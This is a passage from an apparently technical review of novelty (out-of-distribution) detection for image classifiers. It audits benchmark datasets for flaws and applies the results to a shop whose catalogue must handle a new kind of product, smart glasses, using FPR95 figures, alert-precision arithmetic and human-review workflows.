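The broader thesis also faces the practical objection that a score can be useful without measuring novelty. Height, which does not measure age, separates toddlers from adults almost perfectly but does badly with sixteen-year-olds. Softmax confidence likewise separates many novel images from known ones, and Li and colleagues accept that existing detectors sometimes achieve reasonable benchmark results.

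Their measurements support both sides. On their hardest collection of new categories, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 83% with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest pretrained network they tested. The proxy improved a great deal but still accepted more than half of the novel images. As the thesis predicts, it also had trouble distinguishing novel images from known images that show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

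A detector can score well on average and still do poorly in such cases. Suppose its AUROC is 0.95 on nine tenths of novel products and 0.60 on the tenth that resembles phones. Its overall AUROC is 0.915, which is a poor guide to how well it detects the smart glasses.

Li and colleagues want new methods that try to answer the right question by directly estimating the probability that an item is novel. But that probability depends on p(x | novel), and photographs of known products contain no information about it. That information has to come from examples of novel products, from their names, or from an assumption, such as that the classifier will be less confident on novel products. "Wrong question" is therefore too harsh a judgment of existing detectors' usefulness, since any detector trained only on known items has to rely on some proxy. The criticism is still a valid reason for caution about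 trusting them, because nothing in training ensures that the proxy works for smart glasses, and a shop can test it only on novel products it already has.

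## Audits of the benchmarks behind reported detection rates

Researchers can test a detector only on novel images that somebody has collected, so a published detection rate depends heavily on that collection. A benchmark pairs a known set, such as ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with a novel set, such as 10,000 plant photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. An image counts as novel if it comes from the novel set, whatever it shows.

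Since 2023, researchers have checked published benchmarks for three faults that the shop's own test could also have. Suppose the shop tests a detector on its listings and on 1,000 pictures of other gadgets from social media. Some of those pictures might include a phone, and the test would wrongly count accepting them as a mistake. If the listings have white backgrounds and the social media pictures don't, a detector that only measured brightness could score perfectly, yet it would accept any smart glasses photographed against a white background. If the training set already included some of the gadgets, the test would no longer measure how well the detector handles new products.

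### Known objects in the novel set

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each set of novel images that researchers commonly use with ImageNet. They counted those showing an object from any of the thousand known categories, leaving out unclear cases.

| Novel set | Images showing a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
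| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps. Places has a category for hayfields, for example, and ImageNet has one for hay. Similarly, the 360 open-set classes that Bendale and Boult used in their early work on unknown objects include organ pipes, although "organ" is a known category. In other cases, a picture happens to contain a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife. Comparing lists of category names can't reveal these incidental objects.

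These images inflate FPR95. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of known objects would also accept about 95% of the known objects in Species, so its FPR95 there would be about 54% instead of zero. The inflation can be greater for better classifiers. In one picture of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a roadside pole, which counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and gave a low confidence, which counted as correctly detecting a novel image.

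When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images of known objects from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. The faulty images had therefore made the difference between the two detectors look smaller. Rozumnyi and colleagues later compared full and cleaned sets with EVA02-L, a large pretrained vision transformer, using the best of 21 detectors for each set. Its average FPR95 was 22.6% on the eleven full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples.

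EVA02-L's FPR95 on SSB-hard fell from 33.1% to 24.0% after cleaning. The near-OOD results in earlier sections that use SSB-hard, including the 61.0% for ANTS, therefore probably make detection look somewhat harder than it is. Some researchers still use the other faulty sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark, although a fifth of the images in the audited sample showed known objects.

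### A clean set and its hardest categories

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 categories, and the researchers inspected every image themselves. They displayed a transformer's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember ImageNet's thousand categories. They discarded any image in which an object from those categories was even partly visible, and any they were unsure about.

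NINCO's separate categories show which novel objects a detector misses. The best combination of classifier and detector in the study used Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. It still accepted most images in several categories.

| Novel category | Known category it resembles | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
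| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

Most people would struggle with the seals and spiders, but not with the donuts and bagels. A transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, whose categories include fur seals, still labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly. A shop could learn little about detecting smart glasses from the average over all 64 categories if the glasses turned out to be one of the hard cases.

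The researchers also tried simple artificial images. With the same transformer, the ViM detector accepted every plain white image as known. With the convolutional network ConvNeXt, both ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white or grey image, while softmax confidence rejected them all. Some of these results should worry a shop that uses white studio backgrounds, because most of the pixels in its product photographs may be white, even though the photographs are not blank.

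NINCO's images contain no known objects, so the benchmark can't test whether a detector flags listings that show smart glasses beside a phone. The shop would still want a person to check those listings.

### Differences in photographic source

Removing known objects doesn't stop a detector from exploiting differences in how people took, selected or processed the photographs. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to isolate the effect of new categories by taking their novel images from ImageNet-21k, which has the same origin as the known set.

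To build ImageNet-OOD, the researchers first removed the known categories and any broader or narrower versions of them. They then removed all living things, because ImageNet's category tree classifies them inconsistently. "Herbivore", for instance, contains pictures of cattle but is not listed as a parent of "cattle". They spent 20 hours choosing categories that people could tell apart from the known ones, which excluded pairs such as violas and violins, and another six hours removing mislabelled pictures. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 categories.

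The table compares it with OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from a different collection. It gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

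ASH beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. No detector in the study, including two not shown here, gained as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. Known objects can't explain much of this difference, because OpenImage-O contains few of them. But the two sets also have different categories, so the table alone doesn't prove that the photographic source produced the gains.

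In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues measured each picture's distance to its nearest ImageNet picture, using a network that had never trained on ImageNet. They then compared pictures of new categories with those in ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known categories. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging the renditions than the new categories.

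When the known images were sketches, every detector had an AUROC below 50% against ImageNet-OOD. Softmax confidence scored 46.4%, ViM 31.8% and k-nearest neighbours 26.3%. The nearest-neighbour detector therefore gave a sketch of a known object a higher novelty score than a photograph of a new one about three times out of four.

Yang and colleagues also applied the detectors to networks with random weights. These networks have learned no categories, so the detectors should perform at chance, an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC was close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that its photographs don't differ from ImageNet's in any simple way. But the detectors flagged blurred pictures as novel and rated noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs, so their scores evidently respond to image quality even when the network is untrained.

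Sellers photograph smart glasses much as they photograph phones, so the source of the photos does little to help a detector tell them apart. This makes the ImageNet-OOD column a better guide for the shop than the OpenImage-O column. Its main limitation is that all 13 networks were convolutional and trained only on ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD ranged from 64.1% with a ResNet-50 to 18.8% with EVA02-L. Changing the classifier can therefore improve detection a great deal, even where changing the detector doesn't.

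### Training data that overlap with the test

Part of EVA02-L's advantage may come from a leak like the one that helped some of Li and colleagues' networks. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, so it had probably seen some of the supposedly novel images with their correct labels.

DINOv3-7B is a useful comparison because it was pretrained without category labels. On NINCO, most of which comes from other sources, it did almost as well as EVA02-L, with a best FPR95 of 18.1% against 16.9%. On ImageNet-OOD it did much worse, at 38.4% against 18.8%. A leak would produce this pattern, but the two networks also differ in many other ways. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for such an effect on NINCO and found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave no special advantage on the categories in that dataset.

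*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a leak with the opposite effect. On a task of sorting scanned documents, a detector that measures how a network's features change when parts of the network are disabled had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The benchmark split treated memos as novel, but the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's reference set of known documents included them, so the benchmark penalized the detector for correctly scoring memos as familiar.

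Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the classifier and refitted the detector. Averaged over five training runs, the detector's AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. The AUROC for ordinary Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

The shop could easily make the same mistake. If it had no photographs of smart glasses, it might use tablets as a stand-in for a new product. It would have to retrain the classifier on laptops and phones only, and remove tablets from the detector's reference set. Otherwise a good detector would accept the tablets as familiar and seem useless.

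Balachandran also proposes a test for such leaks that needs no retraining. It flags a benchmark if a simple classifier given labelled examples separates the two sets with an AUROC of at least 0.95, but the best detector without such examples scores below 0.65. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

The test flagged only one of 24 standard pairings of known and novel sets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the novel set, which Balachandran attributes to real difficulty instead of a leak. This result is reassuring about only one kind of fault, since the test did not flag STL-10 as a novel set for CIFAR-10, although the two share nine of their ten categories. All 24 pairings used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the known set, so the result doesn't extend to ImageNet. The study is a preprint by a single author, and the faulty document split was not a published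 standard.

### Detectors that recognise a collection

Some researchers fit a detector with examples from the novel set, then test it on other images from the same set. The detector cannot score well by memorising individual images, but it might still learn to recognise that particular collection, which would not help with products from anywhere else.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the reported improvement disappears when the whole collection is new to the detector. They fitted a detector on half of one novel set and tested it on the other half. Then they fitted it on the other novel sets instead and repeated the test. The table gives the average AUROC.

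| Detector | ImageNet, same set | ImageNet, unseen set | CIFAR-100, same set | CIFAR-100, unseen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting on novel images | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear fit to 13 summary numbers | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear fit to the feature vector | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, fitting to the feature vector seemed to add almost ten points, but the gain was only 2.5 points on an unseen collection. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of nearly 14 points became a loss of six.

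For linear detectors, Lee and Kang give a formula for the difference. Let Δ be the arrow from the average known feature vector to the average feature vector of the novel set t, and let θ be the angle between this arrow and the average arrow for the other novel sets. Then

lost separation = ‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

The length ‖Δ‖ is measured in standard deviations of the detector score. A detector fitted on set t measures along Δ and gets the full separation. One fitted on the other sets measures along the average of their vectors, at an angle θ to Δ, and gets only ‖Δ‖ · cos θ. Suppose smart glasses are 3 standard deviations from the known products. A detector fitted on smart glasses would have an AUROC of 98.3%. One fitted on smartwatches and e-readers instead would have an AUROC of 97.3% if cos θ were 0.91, but only 81.2% if it were 0.42.

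Lee and Kang measured those average cosines for two kinds of input. The lower one is for inputs that show which known categories an image is close to. To test whether this information causes the problem, they fitted detectors on an image's distances to all the known categories, either in a fixed order or sorted from nearest to farthest. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which category each belongs to. The loss on an unseen collection was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with sorting.

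This suggests that the detectors partly learned what each collection shows, as well as any difference in photographic style. A detector fitted on smartwatches might learn that novel items are close to phones and far from laptops, which would not help it detect a new product that resembles a laptop.

Most post-hoc detectors are much less exposed to this problem. Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's separate validation images did not measurably inflate the results, and the AUROC on ImageNet was 89.4% either way. The study is a recent preprint covering two benchmarks, and its formula describes neural-network detectors only by analogy.

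### New objects found inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues found novel images in the known set itself. Some images in ImageNet's validation set are mislabeled, and a few of those show objects that belong to none of the thousand categories. These images were collected the same way as the known ones, so a detector is much less likely to tell them apart by their source.

An earlier project had reviewed all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a category. It had marked 474 of these as outside ImageNet's categories and the rest as uncertain. Two trained annotators then examined each picture independently, with five kinds of evidence:

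- a description from the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the known categories that a vision-language model ranked closest to the picture
- the known categories that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and a verdict required all three to agree. A picture counted as novel only if it showed a clearly nameable object that was not on ImageNet's list, with no known object anywhere in the picture. The annotators accepted 655 pictures as novel, found known objects in 962, and judged 980 ambiguous. Even among the 474 pictures that the earlier project had marked as outside ImageNet, 197 contained a known object.

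The 655 pictures make up Fi-ImageNet-1k and cover 522 concepts. In 358 of the pictures, the object is closely related to its original label, such as a concert tuba labelled "French horn" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Others show something only loosely related to the label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

Every combination of classifier and detector did badly. The lowest FPR95 among eight supervised classifiers and 21 detectors was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B with a version of relative Mahalanobis distance. Another 22 classifiers did no better. With a ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2% of the novel images. As on ImageNet-OOD, choosing a better detector helped only modestly. For EVA02-L, FPR95 was 70.5% with softmax confidence and 65.0% with the best detector.

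Vision-language models did no better when given only the known names. Adding negative names helped, and the closely related names described earlier, supplied by GPT-5.4, helped more than distant ones.

| Model | Known names only | Distant names from WordNet | Close relatives | True names of the novel objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 8.7% |
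| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Average of eight models | 77.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 13.8% |

Combining the close relatives with the WordNet names gave SigLIP2-g an FPR95 of 51.2%, the lowest of any usable method. The last column requires knowing the true names in advance, so it isn't usable in practice, but it agrees with Xu and colleagues' result that the right names remove most of the errors. The annotators also used GPT-5.4 to help name the objects, so its list of relatives may match the final labels unusually well.

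With 655 images, an FPR95 of 65% is uncertain by less than four points either way, so the small sample isn't a serious problem for the main result. But the two best detectors for a given classifier often differ by less than that, so the set is too small to rank them reliably.

The selection of the pictures is a bigger concern. All of them had already misled ImageNet's labellers, so they are harder than a random sample of new objects. ImageNet's training images went through similar labelling and probably contain similar mistakes. A classifier trained on tubas labelled "French horn" would have learned to accept tubas. A shop that collected its training photographs before smart glasses existed would not have this problem with them. The work is also a preprint from September 2026, and the images are due to be released only after acceptance, so other researchers can't yet check the labels.

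### Which figures apply to smart glasses

The table compares six novel sets using the same two classifiers. Each FPR95 comes from whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that set, so a shop that had to choose its detector in advance would probably do worse.

| Novel set | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
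| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

EVA02-L accepted about one in 80 of the plants as known objects, but almost two in three of the objects in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The plants are easier to detect because most of them look nothing like the known objects and they come from a different source. Smart glasses resemble products the classifier already knows and their photos come from the same source, so the plant result doesn't show that a shop would catch nearly all of them.

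Far-OOD scores can even lead to choosing the wrong method. Averaged over the eight vision-language models, distant names from WordNet gave an FPR95 of 1.2% on the plants, compared with 40.4% for close relatives. On Fi-ImageNet-1k the close relatives did better, so a shop that chose its list of names by testing on plants would get the worse list for smart glasses.

ImageNet-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k are the most relevant sets because their novel images come from the same source as the known ones. Results on them suggest that a basic ResNet-50 would accept between 64% and 80% of comparable new products. For EVA02-L the range is 19% to 65%, and the lower figure may be partly due to the model's earlier training on ImageNet-21k. Neither set consists of studio product photographs, and a thousand categories include many more possible look-alikes than three do.

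Smart glasses are more like the objects in ImageNet-OOD than those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, because people rarely mistake them for phones. A detector could still miss them. The best detector on NINCO accepted 84% of the donuts as in-distribution, even though people can tell a donut from a bagel.

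## Evidence from product catalogues

Unlike the images in a benchmark, a catalogue listing has a title and usually a description, so a detector can use text as well as the photograph. New kinds of product are also rare among a shop's listings, whereas some benchmarks contain about as many images of new classes as of known ones.

### Rejecting unseen products on Amazon

*Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment closest to the shop's problem, a test of whether software can reject products from categories it hasn't been given. The experiment used Amazon product descriptions instead of photographs and predates the language models that shops now use, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

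The researchers counted each path to the end of a branch in Amazon's category tree as one category. They set aside 100 categories for testing and treated 25, 50 or 75 of them as known. They stored 100 examples from each known category, then tested on 50 other products from each of the 100 categories. The correct answer for a product from an unknown category was to reject it.

Their method, L2AC, compares a new item with the stored examples.

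1. A neural network turns the item's description into a list of numbers.
2. For each known category, the software finds the five stored examples most similar to the item.
3. A matching network gives each of these five pairs a similarity score between 0 and 1.
4. Another network combines the five scores into p_c, the probability that the item belongs to category c.

The software rejects the item if the largest p_c is 0.5 or less. Otherwise it picks the category with the largest p_c.

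The matching networks learned from 900 other categories. In training, they compared each item with its closest neighbours from its own category and from each of the nine most similar other categories. They therefore learned to predict whether an item fits a set of examples, in any category. To add a category, a shop only has to store some examples of it.

The probabilities don't have to add up to one. Suppose the smart glasses get 0.30 for phone, 0.12 for tablet and 0.05 for laptop. L2AC rejects the glasses, whereas a rule that rescaled the probabilities to add up to one would report "phone" at 64%. The method can still fail if the seller's description reads like a phone's. A description mostly about the camera, the battery and the Bluetooth connection might push the phone probability above 0.5.

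The main competing method was DOC, an earlier classifier that also gives each category its own yes-or-no output. It rejects items either at a fixed threshold of 0.5 or at thresholds fitted to the training data. The table gives weighted F1 scores in percent.

| Method | 25 known | 50 known | 75 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOC, fixed threshold | 53.3 | 70.6 | 81.2 |
| DOC, fitted thresholds | 85.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
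| DOC with L2AC's text encoder, fitted thresholds | 88.5 | 84.8 | 83.9 |
| L2AC | 93.1 | 86.5 | 84.7 |

F1 combines precision, the share of items placed in a category that belong there, with recall, the share of a category's items that are placed in it. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the known categories and the rejected group, weighting each by its number of test items.

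With 25 known categories, three quarters of the test items are novel, so the score mostly measures how well a classifier rejects novel items. Software that rejected everything would score 64.3%, higher than DOC with a fixed threshold. With 75 known categories, the score mostly measures ordinary classification, and L2AC leads DOC with fitted thresholds by only half a point. When Xu and colleagues gave every category equal weight, one version of DOC beat L2AC in the 75-category test, 88.3% to 88.1%.

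L2AC's advantage was therefore largest where novel products outnumbered known ones, whereas in the shop known products outnumber novel ones. Unlike DOC, L2AC also needed no retraining from scratch for each set of known categories, an advantage that doesn't depend on how common novel products are.

The selection of products probably made the test easier. To keep categories from overlapping, the researchers removed every product that belonged to more than one. Smart glasses are arguably both eyewear and electronics, so this rule would tend to exclude products like them. The researchers also did not deliberately choose novel categories that resembled known ones.

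### What Shopify reports about its classifier

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has described its product classifier in several posts. These posts are the company's own account and include no independent measurements.

In a May 2025 post, Shopify traces its product classifier back to 2018, when the company used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on word counts weighted by rarity. A 2020 version combined text with images. By 2025 the company was using a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, which chooses among more than 10,000 categories. The system makes over 30 million predictions a day, and merchants accept 85% of the categories it predicts.

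The model runs twice for each product, first to predict the category and then to look for the attributes that belong to that category. If it filed smart glasses under phones, the second run would look for a phone's attributes. Shopify also uses categories for search and tax calculations, so one wrong label can cause errors there too.

The company says its models can classify products they have never seen before. That helps with an unfamiliar phone, which already has a correct category, but it doesn't create a category for a new kind of product. The system checks its output against the rules of the category list, so it presumably wouldn't publish a new category generated by the model.

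The 85% acceptance rate is weak evidence of how well the system handles new kinds of product. A merchant selling smart glasses might accept "phone" because the list offers nothing better, or because the suggestion looks official. If 100 of 100,000 listings were smart glasses, they could change the acceptance rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Shopify's posts don't include the most relevant figure, which is how many novel products the system misfiled with high confidence.

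Raghavan and Tejedor, a machine-learning engineer and a taxonomist at Shopify, wrote in October 2025 about how the company's category list changes. They admitted that Shopify used to recognise the need for new categories only after merchants had listed products that didn't fit. So for some time after a new kind of product arrived, every available label described it poorly.

Shopify now uses language-model agents to look for gaps in its list of product categories. One agent checks the list's structure for problems such as missing branches. Another reads product titles, descriptions and the categories that merchants invent. The software merges their proposals, other models filter them, and people review what remains. According to Raghavan and Tejedor, a human expert might analyse a few categories a day, while the agents can cover hundreds.

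They first tried this approach on the telephony branch, which would include a shop's phones. Their worked example adds a new attribute rather than a new category. An agent detected that sellers of chargers, cases and wallets often mention MagSafe, a magnetic attachment standard, and proposed a yes-or-no field for it. The judge checked that no such field existed and approved the proposal with 93% confidence.

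The agent that reads merchants' text could notice smart glasses even if their photographs look like phones. But it needs listings to read, so only the agent that examines the list's structure could propose the category before the first pair went on sale. Shopify gives no figures for how early its agents find new categories or how many they miss.

### Category lists and unsettled names

Many shops use a public category list instead of writing their own. Google's list for sellers has 5,595 categories and had not changed since 21 September 2021 when WebAppick, which makes product-feed software, checked it on 19 October 2026. Three of the language files date from February 2015 and have 5,427 categories, all of which are also in the 2021 version. Google therefore added 168 categories in more than six years.

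The published file may differ from the list Google uses internally. Google says it automatically assigns every product a category from a "continuously evolving" taxonomy, and that sellers can override that category only in specific cases.

Shopify updates its public category list more often. It plans to release stable versions at the start of a quarter, and in October 2024 it announced new categories in clothing, home and garden, sporting goods and other areas (Shopify, 2024). A shop that adopts every quarterly version could still wait three months for a new category, even if everyone agrees it is needed.

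These dates don't show whether either list has an entry for smart glasses, or when it was added. A shop has to search the current version of its own list and should try several names. For example, in one listing the retailer Knoxlabs calls an upcoming product both "Intelligent Eyewear" and "smart glasses", and places it in a growing category of "AI glasses".

Sellers also disagree about where products like smart glasses belong. Epson puts its *Moverio BT-35E Smart Glasses* page in a section for wearables. The online shop BeingShipped puts smart glasses in a broad category of computing devices, where the first product is a laptop. A classifier trained on that shop's labels would learn to group smart glasses with laptops, so "laptop-like" would be the right answer under those labels.

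A catalogue can also omit a category deliberately. WebAppick notes that Google's list has no entry for robot vacuums, which go under "Vacuums", or for jeans, which go under "Pants". When nothing matches exactly, the guide recommends the closest broader category. A shop could likewise file smart glasses under "Electronics" until it decides on a more precise label.

A classifier that works through the list level by level could follow this rule by stopping early, but designers sometimes prevent it from doing so. *Cross-Platform E-Commerce Product Categorization and Recategorization* (Gross, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask that permits only subcategories of the category already chosen. If such a classifier chose "Telephony" for the smart glasses, its remaining options would all be kinds of telephone equipment. The mask guarantees a valid path through the list, but that path can still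 lead to the wrong category.

### Thirty-six catches in 5,031 alerts

Suppose the 100 novel items in the earlier example of 100,000 listings are all smart glasses, and the detector has an FPR95 of 64%, about the best result for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known products, the detector catches 36 of the smart glasses and raises 4,995 false alerts. About one in 140 of the 5,031 alerts is correct.

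In general, if π is the share of novel listings, r is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of known products it flags by mistake, then

share of alerts that are right = π · r / [π · r + (1 − π) · f]

The table keeps the 95% threshold and 100,000 listings but changes the other numbers.

| Smart glasses among the listings | Share caught | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
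|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 36 | 4,995 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 3,600 | 4,500 | 44% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 18,000 | 2,500 | 88% |

Even if the detector caught every pair of smart glasses, 98% of its alerts would still be wrong, because the threshold also flags familiar products. Its F1 score for novel items is 1.4% when one listing in a thousand is novel, but would be 51% if half the listings were. In the Amazon experiment, between 25% and 75% of the test products were novel, so that experiment's F1 scores don't apply to an ordinary catalogue.

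A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts. With 36 catches, half the alerts would be right if only 36 were false, so the shop would have to accept 99.96% of known products. But the detector would also catch fewer smart glasses at that threshold, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many fewer.

Reviewing the original 5,031 alerts at 20 seconds each would take 28 hours, or about 47 minutes for every pair of smart glasses found. At the same threshold, a system that makes 30 million predictions a day would produce about 1.5 million alerts a day, too many for people to check one by one.

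### Grouping alerts and reading titles

The shop can reduce the work by grouping similar alerts before a person looks at them. Suppose software sorts the 5,031 alerts into 250 groups of about 20, and the reviewer opens three listings from each. Checking those 750 listings takes just over four hours. The reviewer will almost certainly see some of the 36 smart glasses if most of them are in two groups, but will see only about five if they are scattered one to a group.

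Gross and colleagues provide some evidence that grouping products can produce useful new categories. They worked with 271,700 fashion products from 40 online shops. Google's category list has no subdivisions for shoes, so they tried to find some from the products themselves.

1. They kept shoe photographs with consistent angles and backgrounds.
2. They computed feature vectors from images and text, then compressed them to fewer dimensions.
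3. They grouped similar products, and split the groups further where that seemed useful.
4. People inspected samples and gave the groups names such as "Sneakers" and "Boots".
5. The researchers retrained their classifier with the new labels.

This produced seven new subcategories on two levels. Average purity, the share of a group's products that belong to its main type, was 89% on the upper level and 86.4% on the lower one. It was still 85% when the retrained classifier sorted a full set of shoes from one retailer, including the less tidy photographs.

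The method split a known category with many products in it, which is easier than finding 100 smart glasses among thousands of phones. Purity also doesn't measure completeness, because a group could contain only smart glasses while most smart glasses remained in the phone section. Ordinary products can form tight groups too, for example when one seller uploads 50 dark photographs, so someone still has to check whether a group is a new kind of product.

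If the classifier gives smart glasses and phones nearly the same feature vectors, grouping products by those vectors would repeat its mistakes. The shop would do better to use features from another model or from the text. In a preliminary comparison by Gross and colleagues, a text classifier was right 95.1% of the time and an image classifier 86.7%. Titles averaged only 37 characters, so even a short title can be informative.

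The photographs in that study also support an assumption made throughout the smart glasses example. Across the 40 shops, 97% of product images had clean backgrounds. Exceptions included one retailer with cluttered backgrounds in 84% of its images.

Searching product titles can find confident mistakes that no alert would catch. Suppose the word "glasses" appears in the titles of 90 of the 100 smart glasses, and also in 200 listings for real phones, tablets and laptops, perhaps because they come with 3D glasses. Searching for the word finds 290 listings, and 31% of them are smart glasses. This works much better than the detector, but only for someone who already knows what to search for.

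The shop can look for products nobody anticipated by searching for words that have recently become common in the phone section but were rare in the training listings. "Eyewear" and "frames" would stand out even before anyone had settled on the name "smart glasses". The signal is weaker when sellers use different names, because each word appears in fewer listings. New phone models and marketing phrases would also introduce new words, so somebody still has to read the results.

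### Sampling the listings that raised no alert

In this example, the detector accepted 64 pairs of smart glasses, which the shop will never find by checking alerts. To estimate how many new products the detector misses, the shop has to check some accepted listings too.

About one in 1,500 of the 94,969 accepted listings shows smart glasses. A random sample of 1,000 has a 49% chance of including at least one pair. The shop would have to check about 4,300 to raise that chance to 95%. If it checks 1,000 and finds no new kinds of product, they could still plausibly make up as much as 0.3% of the accepted listings, or about 285.

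The shop can narrow the search to listings that are more likely to be new products. Suppose all 64 are among 5,000 accepted listings whose product codes first appeared this month. A random sample of about 230 of those listings has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 64. The shop should still check a small sample of the other listings, since a seller might reuse an old code or leave the field blank.

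Some commercial systems send mainly uncertain cases for further checks. Gross and colleagues describe one at a European company that tracks online sales. A text model classifies all new products every week, and only those it classifies with low confidence go on to a larger model that also uses the photograph. If the text model labels a pair of smart glasses as a phone with high confidence, the product doesn't go on to the larger model.

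Shopify's system has a partial safeguard against confident errors. In a recap of a 2025 conference talk, Shopify says it collects low-probability predictions for retraining and also uses language models to flag poor predictions for human review. A language model that sees the title and photograph could flag a label that the classifier assigned with high confidence. How often this happens with new kinds of product is unknown, and a language model similar to the classifier might make the same mistake.

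### One listing from alert to retraining

The seller's second photo of the smart glasses has a low energy score, which raises an alert. The third photo, a close-up, scores high enough to go straight into the phone section. The first possible error is therefore that the detector never flags the listing.

The software then groups the alert with others. It might put the glasses with other smart glasses, or with badly lit phones that also have low scores. In the second case, a reviewer who opens three of the phones would dismiss the whole group as a lighting problem. Also using the product title to form groups makes this less likely.

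A reviewer now sees the photo, the title and the suggested label. After more than a hundred false alerts in a row, it is easy to click "phone" again. The suggestion can also influence the decision. Shopify lets the people who label its test products accept a suggestion, reject it or search the full list, and uses randomisation to measure and correct their bias. Without a "none of these" button, a reviewer would have to choose an existing label even when none fits, just as the classifier does.

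If the photo shows smart glasses beside the phone they connect to, the reviewer has to decide what is for sale. Feedonomics, a company that manages product listings for retailers, recommends filing a bundle under its main product. Under that rule, "phone" would be correct for a phone sold with free smart glasses and wrong for smart glasses photographed with a phone.

Once several reviewers have rejected the label, somebody has to decide whether to create a new category. Creating categories too early fills the list with ones that contain only a few products, while waiting leaves the glasses in the wrong category. The shop might also create separate categories for "AI glasses" and "smart glasses", or define the new category so loosely that it includes virtual-reality headsets. Raghavan and Tejedor describe an agent that looks for equivalent definitions, such as "golf shoes" and "athletic shoes"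 with golf as the activity. The agent could help find duplicates, but what the category should include remains a business decision.

The shop then collects training examples. It should include the 36 smart glasses that raised alerts, and use titles and similar photographs to find the 64 that didn't. The 36 were the easiest for the detector to distinguish from phones, so a classifier trained only on them may continue to mislabel the others, which look more like phones. If the shop takes examples from a group with 85% purity and doesn't check them, about 15 in every 100 will have the wrong label.

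The shop also has to look for smart glasses already labelled "phone" in its training data. Otherwise the retrained classifier learns from some examples that smart glasses are a separate category and from others that they are phones. The risk is greater for a shop that automatically adds confident predictions to its training set, because every confident mistake becomes a training example.

Once it has clean examples, the shop can retrain the classifier with four outputs. There may be thousands of phones for every pair of smart glasses, so the classifier's average loss could be low even if it performs poorly on the new category. The shop should test it on smart glasses from sellers who supplied no training examples, and report that result separately from overall accuracy. L2AC would avoid retraining, but its known categories had 100 stored examples each, and the alerts supplied only 36.

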